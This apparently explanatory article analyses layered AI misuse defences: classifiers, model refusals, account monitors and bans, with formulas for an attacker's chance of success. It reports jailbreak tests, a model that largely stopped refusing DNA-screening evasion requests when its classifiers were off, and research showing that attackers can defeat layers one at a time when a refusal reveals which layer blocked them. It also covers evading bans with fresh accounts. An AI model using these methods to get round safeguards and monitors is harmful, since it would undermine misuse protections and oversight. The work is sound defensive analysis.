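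In jailbreak tests of the same system, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop hacking tools, and the company added countermeasures. Four private testing firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which stage had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's staff could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, and their success may be due more to that access than to any lack of skill at the firms.

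### A failed layer behind a working one

The most direct evidence about a single broken layer in a current system comes from OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released it in November 2026, and SecureBio had been testing it since late October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, describes the company's safeguards as "defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions of the model, some with the biological classifiers switched off. In one set of requests, testers asked for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With the classifiers off, earlier models had refused all of these requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 percent.

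In some of the other cases, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped. SecureBio notes that this reduces the direct risk, but that the user could still apply the help to a harmful sequence.

With the full production safeguards on, the system refused 100 percent of the same requests throughout. This clearly demonstrates a veto rule, because the classifiers stopped everything even though the model had almost completely failed on this task. But SecureBio's requests were not jailbreaks aimed at the classifiers. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model.

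Because the other layer still worked, a company that tested only the complete system would have recorded a perfect score both before and after the model's refusals collapsed. Alotaibi and Ahmed showed that testing layers separately gives a poor estimate of how the whole stack performs, and SecureBio's result shows that testing only the whole stack can miss a failed layer, so developers need both kinds of test.

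SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the set with the classifiers off. The weakness may have been part of a wider one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as saying that the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

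The repair also matters for trusted access. SecureBio points out that a developer may switch classifiers off for vetted users. If someone steals such an account, the model's own refusals may be the only real-time layer left.

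## Monitors, repeated attempts and what a refusal reveals

A thief who takes over a vetted user's account will probably need several tries to get a harmful answer from the model. Each failure gives the company a chance to notice him, if it has a monitor that tracks them.

A filter has one chance to stop an attack, because the attacker gets an answer if the filter wrongly allows the request and no other layer blocks it. A monitor can miss the same request and still end the campaign, because it tracks an account's activity over days or weeks, which gives evidence time to build up.

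Some misuse is visible only at this level. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A single post written for such a network may look like an ordinary post. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes a similar problem, in which a hacker combines individually permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and products. In both cases, a filter that judges one exchange at a time has little evidence of misuse.

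### The chance of success before a ban

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or loses his account. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads the company to close the account, and *P* the chance that he succeeds before the account is closed.

He succeeds on the first attempt with probability *s*. With probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) he fails but nobody notices, and he is back where he started. So

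*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = *s* ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*]

Without a monitor, *d* is 0 and *P* is 1, so anyone who keeps trying eventually gets through. If *s* is 1 percent, raising *d* from 5 percent to 50 percent lowers *P* from 17 percent to 2 percent.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker can expect 99 failures for each success. A monitor that misses 19 failures out of 20 still stops five attackers in six, even though a filter with the same miss rate would be nearly worthless, because the monitor has to detect only one of an attacker's many failures.

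The table shows how *P* changes with the strength of the blocking layers and the monitor. The last two columns are for an attacker who opens a new account after each ban, up to ten in all.

| Success per attempt (*s*) | One account, *d* = 5% | One account, *d* = 50% | Ten accounts, *d* = 5% | Ten accounts, *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 17% | 2.0% | 84% | 18% |
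| 10% | 69% | 18% | nearly 100% | 87% |

A company can get from 17 percent to 2 percent either by making the blocking layers ten times harder to pass or by making the monitor ten times more sensitive. But a monitor helps little behind weak layers, because an attacker who succeeds quickly leaves few failures to detect. OpenAI tested its models, without their other safeguards, on hacking prompts written to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. If Astra's own training were the only obstacle, an attacker with such prompts would face conditions close to those in the bottom row of the table.

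OpenAI also runs an evaluation in which an automated attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If attempts are independent, a model that withstands 99 percent of single attempts will withstand all 100 attempts in a series only about 37 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that the company closes the account immediately. Many monitors work offline, however, and an attacker can go on trying while the review is under way. If he makes 100 more attempts before the ban, his chance of success becomes

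*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)

which is 70 percent when *d* is 5 percent and 64 percent when *d* is 50 percent. With a delay that long, it hardly matters how sensitive the monitor is. An automated attacker could make those attempts very quickly, so a company needs some way to slow or restrict a suspicious account before anyone has finished reviewing it.

An attacker is less likely to succeed if he needs help repeatedly. OpenAI expects would-be poisoners to need this, and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow them down. If *d* is 5 percent, an attacker's chance of success is 17 percent for one answer, but about 1 in 7,500 if he needs five answers and a new jailbreak for each. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because he can reuse it.

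### Fresh accounts

A ban is only as good as the company's ability to keep the same person from coming back. With one account and a *d* of 5 percent, the attacker fails 83 percent of the time. With ten accounts he has to fail ten times in a row, so his chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.168)¹⁰ = 84 percent

A more sensitive monitor makes the attacker use more accounts. At a *d* of 5 percent he needs 4 accounts for a better than even chance of success, and at 50 percent he needs 35. If accounts are free, 35 may not be much of an obstacle, but an identity check makes each one more expensive.

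Companies can also link accounts. Let *ℓ* be the chance that closing one account shuts the attacker out for good, because the company recognises his other accounts and any new ones. If he could otherwise open as many as he liked, his chance of ever succeeding is

*P* ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)*ℓ*]

The earlier formula also applies to whole accounts instead of single attempts. With *P* at 17 percent and no linking between accounts, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. Linking that works half the time lowers his chance of success to 29 percent, and linking that works one time in ten lowers it to 67 percent.

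OpenAI says enforcement may include banning a user's other accounts and trying to detect and stop new ones. Enforcement is harder when another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, because thousands of people may reach the model through that company's single account. The company can attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

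Identity checks give attackers a reason to steal accounts that have already passed them. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, which gives vetted security specialists wider access to hacking capabilities, therefore requires individual members to turn on stronger account protection. Members who haven't turned it on get only standard access.

### Honest users leave traces too

A monitor that counts refusals will also count the mistaken ones. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, so someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests in a year would get 0.5 refusals on average. If refusals fell on users at random, the chance of five or more in a year would be about 1 in 6,000. An attacker who succeeds in 1 percent of attempts would reach a fifth refusal before a first success 95 percent of the time. If the assumption of randomness held, closing every account after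 five refusals would therefore stop most such attackers before they succeeded and affect very few ordinary users.

However, refusals aren't randomly distributed among users. A toxicologist might get five in a morning, while most people never get one. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in fields where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It may respond to a flagged account by suggesting that the user apply for trusted access.

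A broad safeguard makes the monitor's task harder. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some sensitive topics. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of interactions. Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. At a rate close to 5 percent, the user with 1,000 ordinary requests a year would trigger the safeguard about 50 times, so five triggers would not suggest an attack. False alarms therefore inconvenience honest users and make an attacker's failed attempts harder to spot.

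Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because a company can only compare today's requests with last week's if it has kept them. Fable 5 users must let Anthropic retain data for 30 days, which Bike4Mind's summary says is for safety monitoring.

### When a refusal shows which layer refused

The formula treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. How much he learns depends on what the refusal reveals.

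Suppose the 1 percent in the example comes from two layers, each of which lets through one in ten variations of a request. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker has to get past both layers in the same attempt, which takes 100 attempts on average. If the system shows which layer refused, he can work on getting past one layer and then the other. He can expect nine failures at each layer and one final success, or 19 attempts in total.

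A third layer of the same kind would raise the average number of attempts needed from 100 to 1,000 without feedback, and from 19 to 28 with it. With feedback, each layer adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it. Feedback also makes him less likely to be caught, because he fails fewer times before he succeeds. For two layers and a *d* of 5 percent, it raises his chance of success before a ban from 17 to 48 percent.

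This is a worst case because it assumes that the attacker can adjust a request to get past one layer without undoing his progress against the others. That may be difficult when all the layers depend on the same text.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a pipeline that had an input filter, a model and an output filter, but no monitor to detect failed attempts. In those tests, the pipeline stopped every catastrophic-misuse request under existing attacks but let through 71 percent under an attack designed for layered defences. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, think that knowing which layer had refused a request was critical to that result.

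Their first piece of advice is to make all refusals alike, in response time as well as format. Timing matters because an input filter can block a request before the model writes anything, whereas an output classifier needs some of the answer first. Uniform refusals are less helpful to honest users. A nursing student who knew that her wording had triggered a filter could rephrase her question, but she can't learn this from a uniform refusal. According to Bike4Mind's summary, Fable 5 users get a notice whenever a weaker model answers instead. A company can give such a notice without revealing which component flagged the request.

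McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies to keep the models they use as production filters strictly separate from any that are publicly available. An attacker can study a public model on his own computer, where the company's monitor can't detect his failed attempts, so *d* in the formula is 0 while he practises. Uniform refusals don't prevent this. An attack the researchers developed on one system still succeeded in a third of cases on another that revealed nothing about its layers.

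Their remaining recommendation is that companies also test the whole pipeline against attacks built for layered systems. A company that tries only existing attacks may think its defence is strong when those attacks are just poorly suited to it. OpenAI says its outside testers could probe likely weak points far more systematically than with ordinary access because it showed them which stage had blocked an attempt.

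The 71 percent is not an estimate for any commercial product. McKenzie and colleagues built their pipeline from openly available models, probably much smaller than the ones companies use, and did not generate training data for the filters on the scale that Anthropic did. These differences probably made the pipeline easier to beat. But they also let the filters wrongly flag 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than a company could tolerate. A realistic limit would have made the filters more lenient. Commercial systems are also harder to protect because they often show an answer as the model writes it. The tests covered only weapons-related requests in English. The researchers still regard defence in depth as a sound principle.

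### Bans and rapid response in 2026

OpenAI's documents describe a series of steps between noticing an account and banning it. When an account reaches a set level of risk, the company may give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. Repeated attempts count against the user. OpenAI may add monitoring, block more of the user's requests, restrict the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

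The intermediate steps are useful when the evidence is too weak for a ban. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for higher-risk accounts, and it gives the monitors more context about those users. This lowers *s* for the people most likely to be attackers without affecting other users. Suppose one account in 100 gets a setting that wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless requests, and the rest get one that wrongly refuses 0.05 percent. If all accounts are equally active, the overall rate is about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent if every account had the stricter setting.

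Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others. Anthropic says that in each case it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. Like linking accounts, sharing intelligence with other companies matters because a banned user may open another account, possibly with a competitor.

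These cases are good evidence that monitors can end campaigns that got past the real-time layers. They don't help estimate *d*, because the list excludes operations that Anthropic missed, and the company says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. It also notes that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards.

In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that tighter restrictions on customers whose use broke its rules could slow its growth. It estimated that these customers accounted for 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026).

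Banning an attacker leaves the weakness they found in place. OpenAI has a rapid-response team that works around the clock to investigate and fix newly discovered jailbreaks. OpenAI is also developing a common rating scale for jailbreaks with other companies. Outside testers send OpenAI every step of each attack so its staff can reproduce it.

Speed matters most for universal jailbreaks, since someone who already has one leaves few failed attempts behind. Finding the jailbreak before an attacker does is better still. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It built an automated system for this, compared it with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers, and recorded the goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. One purpose was to prepare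 for state-sponsored teams, which may be more capable than bounty hunters.

Many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood", according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). Some of the newest translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers want to inspect this activity directly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

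Both documents mainly address misbehaviour by the AI system itself. Monitoring for human misuse is easier in one respect, because the user has to put requests into words even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning about them.
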